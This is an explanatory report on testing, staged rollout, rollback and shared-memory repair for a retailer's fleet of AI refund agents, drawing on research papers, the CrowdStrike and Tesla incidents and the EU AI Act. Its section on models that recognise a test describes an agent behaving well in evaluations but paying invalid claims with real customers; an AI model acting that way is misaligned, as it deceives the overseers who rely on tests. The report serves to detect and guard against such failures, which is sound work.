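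Some tasks can't be replayed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) could reconstruct only 70 of 94 agent runs (74%), because the others had printed values that change from run to run. If the refund tasks that can't be replayed are also the more complicated ones, the test results will look better than the fleet's real performance. The retailer should report the share of tasks it couldn't replay and test similar cases by hand.

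OpenAI points out that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, which are the most informative evidence of how a model behaves in use. Its researchers found public chat collections a useful starting point, but not a replacement for representative traffic. The retailer can test on its own refund logs, which suit its purpose better than public chats or a provider's general traffic, provided it first removes customers' personal details.

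### Models that recognise a test

A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave better in tests than it does with real customers, and running more of the same tests won't correct for this. Test cases often contain clues, such as an invented name, an unusually neat request or a tool that always responds instantly. If an agent pays invalid claims only when it classifies the customer as real, it could handle all 30,000 artificial claims in a test correctly.

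Replay removes many of these clues because the conversations are real. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and much more often in traditional tests. This is good evidence that replay looks natural to a model, but a model could recognise a test without showing it. For agents, the simulated tools have to look natural too, including their delays, error messages and order numbers.

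Some providers hide their models' reasoning, so the retailer may be unable to read it. It can still vary how realistic its test claims are and check whether agents follow the rules less often as the claims become more lifelike. Before release, it can also record the failure rate it expects, then compare that with results on real claims. If it expects 10 wrong payments in 100,000 tasks and the new version makes 40 in the same number of real tasks, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The model may have recognised the test, or the test cases may not have resembled real claims. Either would be a reason to halt the release and fix the test before relying on it again.

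## Releasing an update in stages

Releasing an update in stages limits how many customers are affected by a failure that the tests missed. The retailer first runs the new version of its refund agents alongside the old one without letting it act. It then deploys the new version to a small share of agents, waits, and compares the results before widening or stopping the release.

### Running the new version without letting it act

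In shadow deployment, the surrounding software sends each live request to both versions but carries out only what the old version proposes. When a customer reports a crushed blender, the new version might propose a $60 refund, which the software records without calling the refund tool. Staff then examine the claims on which the versions disagree, so a 1% disagreement rate on 100,000 claims would give them 1,000 to examine. Running both versions on every request costs extra. Like replay, shadow deployment can't show how customers would respond to the new version.

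In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested shadow deployment as part of a seven-stage pipeline for upgrading an embodied agent. They used a simulated robot arm with three skills: grasping, aligning and placing objects. The pipeline registers a new version of a skill, checks its compatibility, tests it in a sandbox, runs it in shadow, activates it, monitors it, and restores the old version if the new one causes problems.

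The compatibility checks test whether existing software can still call the skill, whether current rules cover everything it may do, whether its behaviour has drifted, and whether the system can recover if it fails. The recovery check is the least familiar. In one example, a new grasping skill succeeds more often but grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. Each action stays within the safety limits, but the procedure for returning to the old version relied on that alignment check. A new refund agent might pay correctly but stop recording why, leaving staff unable to trace any mistakes.

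The main experiment ran three strategies through six rounds of upgrades, 15 times each. An activation is unsafe if the newly activated version leads to unsafe behaviour.

| Strategy | Task success, final round | Unsafe activations, final round | Runs of a task that broke or nearly broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original skills | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Install every new version | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
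| Use the pipeline | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The safety gain is large, but the pipeline kept only about a quarter of the benefit of upgrading, whereas Qin and colleagues conclude that it keeps most of it. The pipeline gained 1.9 points over the original skills, compared with 7.4 for installing everything. Success varied so much between runs that neither gain is precise.

In a screening experiment, the compatibility checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones. The six faulty versions that got through had only slight faults. Shadow deployment revealed 40% of the regressions found before activation, including unstable retrying, which never appeared in the sandbox. When the researchers exposed activated versions to sensor noise, delays and unfamiliar conditions, rollback restored safe operation in 79.6% of attempts.

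Another experiment tested the pipeline under three sets of rules, the strictest for robots that work near people. The paper reports that the pipeline caught every faulty version, but it also reports "false accept" rates of 54 to 64%. By the paper's definition, those rates would mean that most faulty versions went live, which contradicts the perfect detection rate. The accompanying text suggests that the rates instead count good versions that were wrongly rejected. If so, the pipeline rejected more than half of the useful upgrades.

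The team estimated the results without each stage to see what it contributed. Unsafe activations rose from zero to 6.2% without shadow deployment and to 10.4% without monitoring after activation. The researchers calculated most of these figures from recordings of the full pipeline, but new runs of two variants came within two percentage points of the estimates.

The results are weak evidence of how often a pipeline would catch faults that nobody anticipated, because the researchers planted the kinds of faults their checks were designed to detect. They also tested only in a simulator and on a single robot. A robot arm can't run two versions of a skill at once, so activating the new version replaced the old one completely. The retailer has 10,000 agents, so it can move a few of them to a new version first.

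### Stage sizes and waiting times

Suppose the retailer starts with 1% of the fleet, or 100 agents, which together handle 10,000 tasks a day. If the new version makes a wrong payment once in 10,000 tasks, then by the 3/*p* rule these agents need to handle 30,000 tasks, which takes three days, for a 95% chance of at least one wrong payment appearing.

Showing that the update is worse than the old version takes longer. If the old version's rate *p*₀ is 1 in 10,000 and the retailer wants to detect a doubling to *p*₁, the number of tasks it needs in each of two equal groups is roughly

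*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (*p*₀ + *p*₁) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The constants come from Kalra and Paddock's formula, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. The result is about 186,000 tasks per group, which takes 100 agents 19 days.

| Share of fleet on the new version | Tasks a day | 95% chance of one failure at 1 in 10,000 | Detecting a doubling of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 3 days | 19 days |
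| 5% | 50,000 | 14 hours | 4 days |
| 10% | 100,000 | 7 hours | 2 days |
| 50% | 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 9 hours |

A larger stage reveals a subtle fault sooner without causing more harm. Detecting the doubling requires running 186,000 tasks on the new version, which causes about 19 extra wrong payments whether the tasks take 19 days or nine hours.

Small stages limit the damage from severe faults. If the new version wrongly paid one claim in ten and staff took an hour to notice, the 100 agents in a 1% stage would make about 42 wrong payments, and the whole fleet would make about 4,200. It therefore makes sense to wait at 1% only long enough to expose severe faults, and longer at 10% or more.

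The table assumes the retailer learns of every failure promptly. Customers complain when an agent rejects a valid claim, but few complain when an agent pays them too much, so staff have to find overpayments by auditing. If they audit one task in ten, every waiting time becomes ten times longer. Customer ratings would be quicker but can mislead, as they did at OpenAI in April 2025. The retailer should also assign claims to the two versions at random and wait at least a full week before judging small differences, because weekend returns may differ from weekday ones.

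### Stopping rules for daily checks

Few operators would wait 19 days before looking at the results, but a standard test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate only if they look once. If they look 20 times at even intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm in a two-sided test rises to about 25%. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that Netflix's developers were repeating single-use statistical tests in this way during canary tests, in which a small random group of users receives a new release first.

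A sequential test stays valid however often people look. It measures how much better the results fit a harmful update than a harmless one. For a doubling of the refund fleet's failure rate, this ratio after *d* days at 1%, with *k* wrong payments so far, is

*M* = 2ᵏ × e⁻ᵈ

*M* starts at 1. Each wrong payment doubles it, and each day divides it by about 2.7, because a doubled rate predicts one extra wrong payment a day. If the update has left the failure rate unchanged, the average value of *M* stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that *M* ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes this rule for checking an agent's work step by step. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, the retailer stops the release when *M* reaches 20.

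Six wrong payments on the first day bring *M* to 64 / 2.7, or about 24, so the release stops that evening. Five bring it to about 12, and the test continues. By day ten, it takes a total of 19 wrong payments to stop the release, whereas a one-sided test planned for a single look on that day would need 16. That is a small increase in exchange for being able to look every day. If the rate has doubled, *M* takes about nine days on average to reach 20.

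This calculation needs a reliable figure for the old version's failure rate, which the other 9,900 agents can supply if they work under the same conditions. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) instead compares the error counts of two releases directly, using a method that works even if error rates rise and fall during the day. When both groups handle equal numbers of tasks and the versions are equally reliable, each new error is equally likely to come from either group.

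*M* can be used to stop a harmful update but not to approve a harmless one, so a harmless update might stay at 1% indefinitely. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a rule that ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter, which also limits how long the test can run. They compare the full range of results as well as the average, because at Netflix the average time before a film starts can stay the same while very long waits become more common. The refund fleet's average payment could likewise stay at $40 while a few customers receive far too much and others too little.

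The retailer will probably track several measures, such as wrong payments, privacy leaks and abandoned claims. Ratios like *M* are statistics called e-values, and *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that their average is also a valid e-value, even when the measures are related. The retailer can therefore apply the threshold of 20 to the average. However, averaging can dilute strong evidence from one measure. If the value is 40 for privacy leaks and near zero for the other two, the average is only about 13, which is below the threshold.

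Adjusting for known differences can shorten the wait. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows this with a streaming company's canary test that compared individual devices. The refund fleet could adjust for the type and value of each claim.

Sequential tests can also reduce the testing needed to choose an update. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of edited agents with the current one on a fixed set of tasks. Its method runs the tasks in random order, reuses the current agent's scores in every comparison and stops once the answer is clear. In six series of rounds in which a small model rewrote its own system prompt, the method used 19.4% of the scores on average and made no wrong decisions. If the budget runs out before the answer is clear, the method returns "undecided" and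 the current agent stays. The refund fleet should likewise keep its current agent when a stage is inconclusive.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software, part of which runs in the core of the Windows operating system. In 2024, it released new code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also keep some machines one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company also distributed data files containing patterns of suspicious behaviour for the software to look for. It sent these files separately so that it could respond quickly to new threats, and neither the staged process nor the customers' version settings applied to them.

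At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty data file, and Windows machines that loaded it crashed. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't received it but didn't repair those that had crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines to be back online.

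CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definition that listed 21 fields for this type of file and software that supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the software never had to read the missing value. One entry in the July file had a specific pattern there, so the software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its data and crashed Windows. An automated validator had approved the file because it assumed the software would supply 21 values.

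CrowdStrike's tests had used a wildcard in that field too. Four earlier sets of patterns had worked since March, and the company partly relied on that record when it released the July file. But none of the four had made the software read the missing value.

CrowdStrike has since added a check that prevents the software from reading past the end of its data, and its tests now try a specific pattern in every field. New patterns go to a canary group and then to larger and larger groups of machines, and the company allows time at each step to measure their effect. Customers can choose when and where to receive them. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code.

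Even a very short stage would probably have exposed this fault, because machines crashed soon after loading the file. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited half an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The need to respond quickly to threats was a poor reason to skip stages entirely, since CrowdStrike could have kept them short.

### Staging memory and retrieval data

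Memory notes and retrieval documents are also data that change how software acts. An operator that stages its models and prompts but sends new documents to every agent at once leaves the same gap as CrowdStrike. A long run of harmless documents is limited evidence that the next one will be harmless, because it may be the first to contain something new, such as prices in two currencies.

Retrieval data is fairly easy to stage. The retailer can build a new search index beside the old one and direct 100 agents to it. Shared memory is harder to stage because the agents in a test group write to it as well as read it.

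Suppose 100 agents, 1% of the fleet, try a new model while sharing the fleet's memory. At the fleet's usual rate, they write 10 notes a day. If one of those notes recommends skipping photographs and 500 tasks a day retrieve it, about 495 of those tasks belong to agents outside the test group. The harm is then no longer confined to the test group, and stopping the release doesn't remove the note. The harm is also harder to detect, because the note causes failures in both groups and makes the difference between them smaller.

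To prevent this, the retailer can give the test group its own writable store and read-only access to the fleet's store, which Claude Managed Agents allows. The test group can still learn from the fleet's store that a flood has closed a courier's depot, but its own notes stay inside the group until the update passes. For a fair comparison, 100 agents on the old version need the same arrangement. With two equal groups, the 19-day estimate for detecting a doubling applies.

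Isolation makes some faults slower to appear. The test group's store gains 10 notes a day, while the fleet's gains 1,000. A fault that appears only after 500 notes would take 50 days to show up in the test group but half a day in the fleet. The retailer therefore still needs the long test sequences before release and should keep watching for such faults after the full release.

### Why copies fail together

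A single mistake can spread across a fleet even without shared memory, because the agents are copies. If a manager gives 100 new employees an ambiguous instruction, they will probably interpret it in several ways, and some will ask what it means. Agents with the same weights and instructions tend to misread it in the same way.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

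*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

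This matters when one model checks another's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose a refund agent and a second model that checks it each accept 10% of invalid claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1%. With one way of reading the models' internal states, Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. In the refund example, these would give 4.2% and 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the checker's error rate would give 2.9%, so a more accurate checker can be worth more than a more different one. In the researchers'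 own data, pairing models across families lowered shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and a second way of reading the models showed a slight rise.

Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations predicted. The 5.2% estimate rests on only 17 problems, but no method of choosing among the models' answers can help when every model is wrong.

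### Uniform and mixed fleets

Different models share errors on problems that are difficult for many of them, which weakens the case for permanently running several models in one fleet. But an update can introduce a fault that only one version has. If half of the refund agents run a different version, such a fault reaches half as many customers. A second provider's model can also keep agents working when the first provider has an outage or retires a model.

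However, a mixed fleet may treat customers with identical claims differently. Agents on different versions may interpret the same memory note in different ways, or misread a half-finished claim that another version hands over. The retailer also has to test every new prompt on both models and diagnose faults in two systems.

Staged release also creates these problems, but only temporarily. Customers expect consistent refund decisions, so a mostly uniform fleet seems the better default, with a few per cent of tasks run on another provider's model to keep the fallback tested. A permanent mix of models is easier to justify for work such as detecting network intruders, where consistency matters less and a shared blind spot could be disastrous. Even there, the operator should first measure whether the models miss different attacks.

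### When the old version has a known fault

While an update is limited to 1% of agents, the rest keep running the old version. If the old version rejects 50 valid refund claims a day and the update would fix this, a 19-day stage leaves about 940 more customers without refunds they are owed.

Releasing the update at once is also risky. Suppose it has a 5% chance of containing a severe fault that would cause 2,000 wrong payments in the day before staff stopped it. The expected harm is 100 wrong payments. If a wrong payment is as bad as a wrong rejection, this equals the harm from two days of the known fault, so a delay of more than two days would do more harm than it could prevent.

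A much shorter stage removes most of the risk. In half a day at 1%, the severe fault would cause about 10 wrong payments, and six would be enough to trigger the stopping rule by then. The delay would cause about 25 more wrong rejections. The retailer could then move to 10% for a few hours before releasing the update to everyone, while continuing to look for subtler faults.

This calculation depends on how likely the repair is to be faulty, which people tend to underestimate when they are in a hurry. Tandem needed several attempts to repair its insulin-pump app in 2024. The retailer can estimate the likelihood from its own records of how often past repairs caused new faults.

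## Rolling back an update

When an update does harm, restoring the previous version is often faster than repairing the new one, because engineers can roll back before they know the cause. The operator must have kept everything the old version needs, and must also deal with whatever the faulty version wrote, started or paid while it was running.

### Tesla's reversal in October 2021

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system, to owners in an early-access programme. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), the new software could break communication between two onboard chips when a car woke from a standby mode. The neural networks that process video on one chip then ran less consistently and sometimes calculated negative speeds for nearby vehicles. This set off false collision warnings and sudden automatic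 braking, so a car behind might have hit the Tesla.

Customers began reporting the fault on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On the others, it turned off collision warnings and automatic braking, restored the nearest available earlier version, or did both. By evening, engineers could reproduce the fault and had written a fix. They tested the fix overnight and began releasing it on Monday morning, turning the safety features back on in each car that installed it. Turning off automatic braking had stopped the false alarms, but it left some drivers without that protection for about a day.

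Tesla decided on Tuesday to file a recall, although cars were already receiving the fix. Manufacturers must report a safety defect even if they repair it quickly, and the filing gave NHTSA the cause, the dates and the number of vehicles. Claims Journal (2021) reported the recall the following week. When Tesla filed on 29 October, it counted 11,704 vehicles, and all but 17 had the fix. An amended filing in December raised the total to 11,728 and listed 39 customer reports that were or might be related, with no known crashes or injuries. Every car had the fix by 12 November.

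Both totals came from Tesla's release records, and the first was 24 vehicles short. An agent operator also needs reliable records of which agents ran a faulty version, or it can't tell whether the rollback has reached them all.

### What to keep for each channel

| Channel | How the operator goes back | What it must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sends requests to the earlier snapshot | Access to that snapshot, and the instructions it worked with |
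| Shared context | Starts sessions with the earlier version | The complete text, settings and tool permissions |
| Shared memory | Attaches an earlier snapshot or repairs individual entries | Dated snapshots, the sources of each entry, and a record of which tasks read it |
| Retrieval data | Sends searches to the earlier index | The old documents, the index and its embedding model |

An operator can sometimes redirect requests to earlier weights just by changing a model name, although OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in 2025 took about 24 hours. If the provider has retired the earlier snapshot, the operator has to use a fallback it has already tested.

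*Managed Agents tutorial* (Nowicki, 2026) demonstrates a prompt rollback on Anthropic's service. An agent sends support tickets to the right team, and a product manager adds a rule that any ticket mentioning API usage goes to the platform team. Billing tickets often mention usage too, and after the change the agent sends two of five billing tickets to the billing team, down from four. Five tickets are too few to establish a regression, but the wording of the rule makes one likely. To roll back, the calling software requests version 1 again, which is still on the server.

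The calling software gets the newest version unless it pins a version number, and anyone with an API key for the workspace can create a new version. Nowicki therefore recommends pinning in production and reviewing any change to the pinned number. Amazon Web Services' *AgentCore Runtime versioning and endpoints* describes a similar system, in which the default endpoint (the address that software calls) moves to each new version automatically, while a named endpoint moves only when the operator changes it.

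A rollback may need to go back more than one version. If a fault was introduced in version 12 of a refund agent and staff noticed it in version 15, restoring version 14 would leave the fault in place. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* advises operators to designate a version they know to be good as the baseline. It also recommends automating the rollback so that it takes under five minutes, and rehearsing it every quarter.

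Restoring a search index is quick if the old index and its embedding model are still available, but the old index lacks any document added since the switch. If the retailer corrected a warranty document last week, restoring last month's index would bring back the error. The retailer has to add such corrections to the old index before using it.

### Tasks that are half finished

If each of the retailer's 10,000 agents handles one task at a time, a rollback catches 10,000 tasks partway through. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) gives an example of what can happen when such a task changes versions. A fraud-detection tool gives a transaction a risk score of 8 out of 10. Before the agent uses the score, engineers release a version that scores from 0 to 100. The agent reads the 8 as very low risk and lets the transaction through without any error message.

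The article on Restate's blog recommends finishing each task on the version that started it, and Restate makes software that does this. In a rollback, however, this would keep the faulty version running. AgentCore sessions also finish on their original version unless the operator terminates them, according to AWS re:Post's *how to delete old runtime versions in agentcore*. If the fault affects one refund task in ten, letting all 10,000 finish would produce about 1,000 more wrong results. Most would finish within 15 minutes, but a claim waiting for a customer's photograph might stay open for days.

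The retailer should therefore interrupt unfinished tasks and restart them on the old version. It could also remove the refund tool from open sessions. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, an operator can change a session's tools only while the session is idle, so the retailer's software would have to interrupt running sessions first.

Restarting an agent can also repeat completed actions, such as paying a customer. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five software frameworks for building agents and found that they differ in whether completed actions run again when a task resumes. CrewAI repeated them, contrary to its documentation. LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers that steps before a pause may run again. LangGraph didn't repeat completed actions after a planned pause but did after a forced shutdown. Khan also had several processes resume the same paused task at once.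 In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the action, even though a person had approved it only once.

The refund tool can prevent double payments whatever the framework does. The software gives each refund a unique key based on the order and item, and the tool rejects a second payment with the same key, so a restarted agent can safely request the refund again.

### Why restoring one component may not restore behaviour

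Suppose a new model misunderstands the refund window, and the retailer returns to the old model. The new model's notes are still in shared memory, so the old model may read them and make the same mistake. It may also misread correct notes if the new model recorded damage on a different scale, much as the fraud-detection agent misread its risk score.

Instructions can cause similar trouble if staff rewrote them for the new model. The retailer should therefore restore the whole fallback set it tested before release, and check that the set can read the current memory. *AgentRewind* (2026) applies a similar principle within a single task by restoring the agent's context and working environment together.

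*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs for outdated information held in both a model's weights and its stored files. Correcting only the weights left 83.4% of later actions relying on outdated information, because summaries and saved procedures still contained it. Withdrawing only the stored items reduced that figure to zero, but the model suppressed just 12.5% of the information it was supposed to forget. Repairing both kept reliance on outdated stored information at zero and raised suppression to 86.4%. A retailer that had trained a model on its own refund cases would need to consider both repairs.

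### Repairing shared memory

Suppose an agent saves a note on Monday morning that customers have 60 days to request a refund, when the policy allows 30. Agents read the note in 2% of tasks, and staff discover it three days later. The fleet has completed three million tasks by then, so the note has reached 60,000 of them. The retailer can repair the damage in five steps:

1. Mark the note as invalid so that searches stop returning it, but keep a copy. Deleting it could destroy the links that staff need for the next step.
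2. Follow recorded sources to every entry derived from the note. If one task in a thousand leaves a note, the 60,000 tasks wrote about 60. Summaries and later notes that drew on those 60 also belong on the list.
3. Quarantine everything on the list, so that staff can read it but agents can't. This comes before anyone decides which entries are wrong, because agents would otherwise keep using them in the meantime.
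4. Rebuild useful entries from the published policy, transcripts and unaffected notes. A note about a closed courier depot can return unchanged, while a note that recommends paying a 45-day-old claim can't.
5. List the actions that agents took after reading the note or anything derived from it. Software can search the transcripts for payments on purchases more than 30 days old. If 5% of the 60,000 tasks led to one, the retailer made 3,000 wrong payments, worth $120,000 at an average of $40.

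The alternative is to restore the whole store from Sunday night's snapshot. That removes the note and everything derived from it within minutes, without tracing. But the fleet wrote about 3,000 notes in those three days, and restoring the store would also delete the roughly 2,940 that came from tasks that never read the wrong rule. It also wouldn't identify the customers who received wrong payments.

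The retailer can combine the two methods by attaching Sunday's snapshot immediately, repairing a copy of the current store, and switching to the copy when it is ready. Agents would be without the last three days of lessons for a few hours instead of permanently. If most notes expire within a week, the retailer may decide that only the list of payments is worth repairing.

### Experiments on tracing and repair

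Many memory systems can't yet carry out these steps. Zhao and colleagues tested six of them by deleting or correcting a source, or changing a tool that stored procedures relied on. Afterwards, 70 to 94% of the affected entries were still available to agents. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a study of five systems, none of which withdrew revoked records every time. Two could return both the revoked record and its replacement, and they ranked the revoked one first. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

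Correcting a false note in an agent's memory isn't enough if conclusions drawn from it remain. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply-chain assistant that received some false facts, drew conclusions from them and later received corrections. When an outdated conclusion stayed in memory after the correction, the assistant answered 90.7% of questions correctly. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%.

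*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared targeted repair with clearing the whole memory store in 150 simulated cases from shopping, travel and customer support. Targeted repair deletes the faulty entries, traces what depended on them and reruns only the steps that affect the final answer. It corrected the answer in 85.3% of cases and kept every good entry. Clearing the store corrected the answer in 40.7% of cases and lost every good entry. Clearing is harsher than restoring a recent snapshot, which would keep older entries.

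When the researchers repeated the request with the repaired memory, 26.6% of the corrected cases failed again. Rerunning every step cut this to 7.1% but needed about 24 model calls per case instead of six. The extra calls would probably be justified for a rule about when to pay. The experiment is weaker evidence for quarantine, because nearly all the derived entries had independent support and the method didn't quarantine any. The researchers also told the method which entries were faulty, which the retailer might need three days to work out.

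It is less clear how complete the source records must be. Zhao and colleagues' method withdraws all affected entries before rebuilding any. With complete records, no affected entries stayed available, but when the team dropped 1% of the links between entries, 17.7% did, since one missing link can hide everything that depends on it. Chae and colleagues had a model record only the sources that materially supported each conclusion. At the greatest depth they tested, the recorded links reached only half of the derived entries, yet repairs that followed them reached at least 95% of the entries that were wrong, compared with about two-thirds for an equal number of randomly chosen links.

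These results are compatible. Zhao and colleagues counted every derived entry that stayed available, whether or not it was wrong, and in the supply-chain simulation only about a quarter were wrong. Some links also don't affect the conclusion. If a refund is valid because the blender was faulty, whatever its age, correcting the purchase date doesn't change the decision. The retailer should still have its software log every note that a task reads, since logging takes few resources and nobody knows in advance which links will matter. If the simulation's proportion holds, about 15 of the 60 quarantined notes would be wrong and staff could restore the rest, though the proportion may differ for real notes.

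Even a complete log of reads can miss a source if information leaves the memory system and comes back, for instance in a customer's email. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that traces derived entries automatically and blocks irreversible actions while other agents' notes are still awaiting checks. In 24 simulated refund episodes, the system prevented every wrong irreversible action with all five models tested. But all nine methods, including this one, failed every case in another group of tests, where agents copied private information into a shared summary without naming the source.

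### Actions that agents have already taken

An operator can always return an agent's context to an earlier point, but *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that the operator can only partly restore the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring it exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever reverses the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

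If a refund agent wrongly marks an order as returned in the retailer's database, the retailer can reverse the change, provided nobody has relied on the entry. Once the agent has paid a customer $60, the retailer can only compensate for the mistake, for example by asking for the money back. This may recover the $60 but not the time or goodwill. If the agent has sent one customer's address to another, the retailer can neither reverse the mistake nor compensate for it, because deleting the message doesn't make the recipient forget the address.

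Reversing an action can also cause new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else then changed it, and restoring the original erased that person's work. A more careful method preserved later edits made in different paragraphs from the agent's and left edits that overlapped with the agent's for a person to resolve. The retailer should restore only the fields that its agents changed in a customer's record, and only if nobody has changed them since.

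Many agent tools can take actions that nobody can undo. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools and found that 333 only read information. They put 115 of the other 203 in the most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders. The ratings are drafts. When one of them reviewed 148 ratings with AI help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the draft had.

Some systems prepare for compensation in advance. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which creates a compensating action for each step when it plans a workflow and runs these actions in reverse order if the workflow fails. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead holds outward-facing actions in an outbox until the whole task passes its checks, so that software can still cancel them.

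The retailer could hold payments for a day in the same way. In the 60-day note example, agents made about 1,000 wrong payments a day, so staff could have cancelled the last 1,000 of the 3,000. But every honest customer would wait a day longer, so it would be better to hold only payments that relied on an unreviewed note.

The other 2,000 payments, worth $80,000, would already have gone out. The retailer might reasonably accept that loss, because the customers did nothing wrong and demanding the money back could lose it more in goodwill than it recovered. If the note had instead given a 14-day window, agents would have rejected valid claims. The retailer should then use its list to find those customers and pay them, since many won't ask again.

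## Who must approve updates to general-purpose agents

The retailer pays for its refund agents' mistakes even when another company's update caused them. A medical device or a car usually has one manufacturer that is responsible for every change. Different parties control the parts of an agent, and each party sees only some of them.

| Change | Who makes it | What that party usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
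| Weights | The model provider | Each customer's instructions, tools and stored notes |
| Surrounding software | The company whose platform runs the agents | Which behaviour matters to a particular business |
| Instructions, settings and documents | The operator, which the law calls the deployer | How the provider trained the model, and what it changed |
| Shared memory | The agents, within limits that the operator sets | Whether a lesson from one task suits the others |

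One company can fill two of these roles, as Anthropic does when it supplies both the model and the platform for Claude Managed Agents.

### A harmful change that nobody had to approve

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, describes a hospital that links AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold. The vendor of the risk system retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of change in advance, so the update needs no new assessment.

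The alarm system's vendor had tested it with the old risk scores. If the update moves a patient from the high-risk to the low-risk group, the alarm will sound only at a worse reading than before, and nurses may arrive too late. The first vendor followed its plan, the alarm vendor changed nothing, and the hospital edited neither system.

A refund fleet has the same weakness. A model provider can test its new weights thoroughly without seeing the note in the retailer's memory that the new model will follow too literally. The provider may not hear about the problem afterwards either. CERRE finds nothing in the EU's AI Act that directly requires a company that modifies a system to notify its original provider, and a provider with many customers can't easily monitor what they build. Only the retailer can assemble the exact combination that its customers will encounter, so it has to run the final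 tests, whatever the others have approved.

### When the EU AI Act requires a new assessment

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide whether a person gets credit. Refund decisions aren't on the Act's high-risk list, so suppose the retailer also buys an agent that ranks applicants for jobs in its shops. Before selling the agent, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the agent against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

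A later change is a "substantial modification" if the vendor didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. If the retailer made the change, the retailer legally becomes the system's provider and takes on the vendor's duties.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer whose HR department starts using such a system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. Together, those changes probably amount to a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify, such as a lower cut-off for the shortlist, a routine retraining on last year's applications, or the vendor's switch to a newer language model. CERRE proposes that official guidance should consider new data sources and system prompts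 that unlock new capabilities, as well as changes to the model, and the legal definition is broad enough to allow this. An unplanned prompt edit, document or memory note could count as a substantial modification if it changed whom the agent shortlists and made the results less accurate or more biased.

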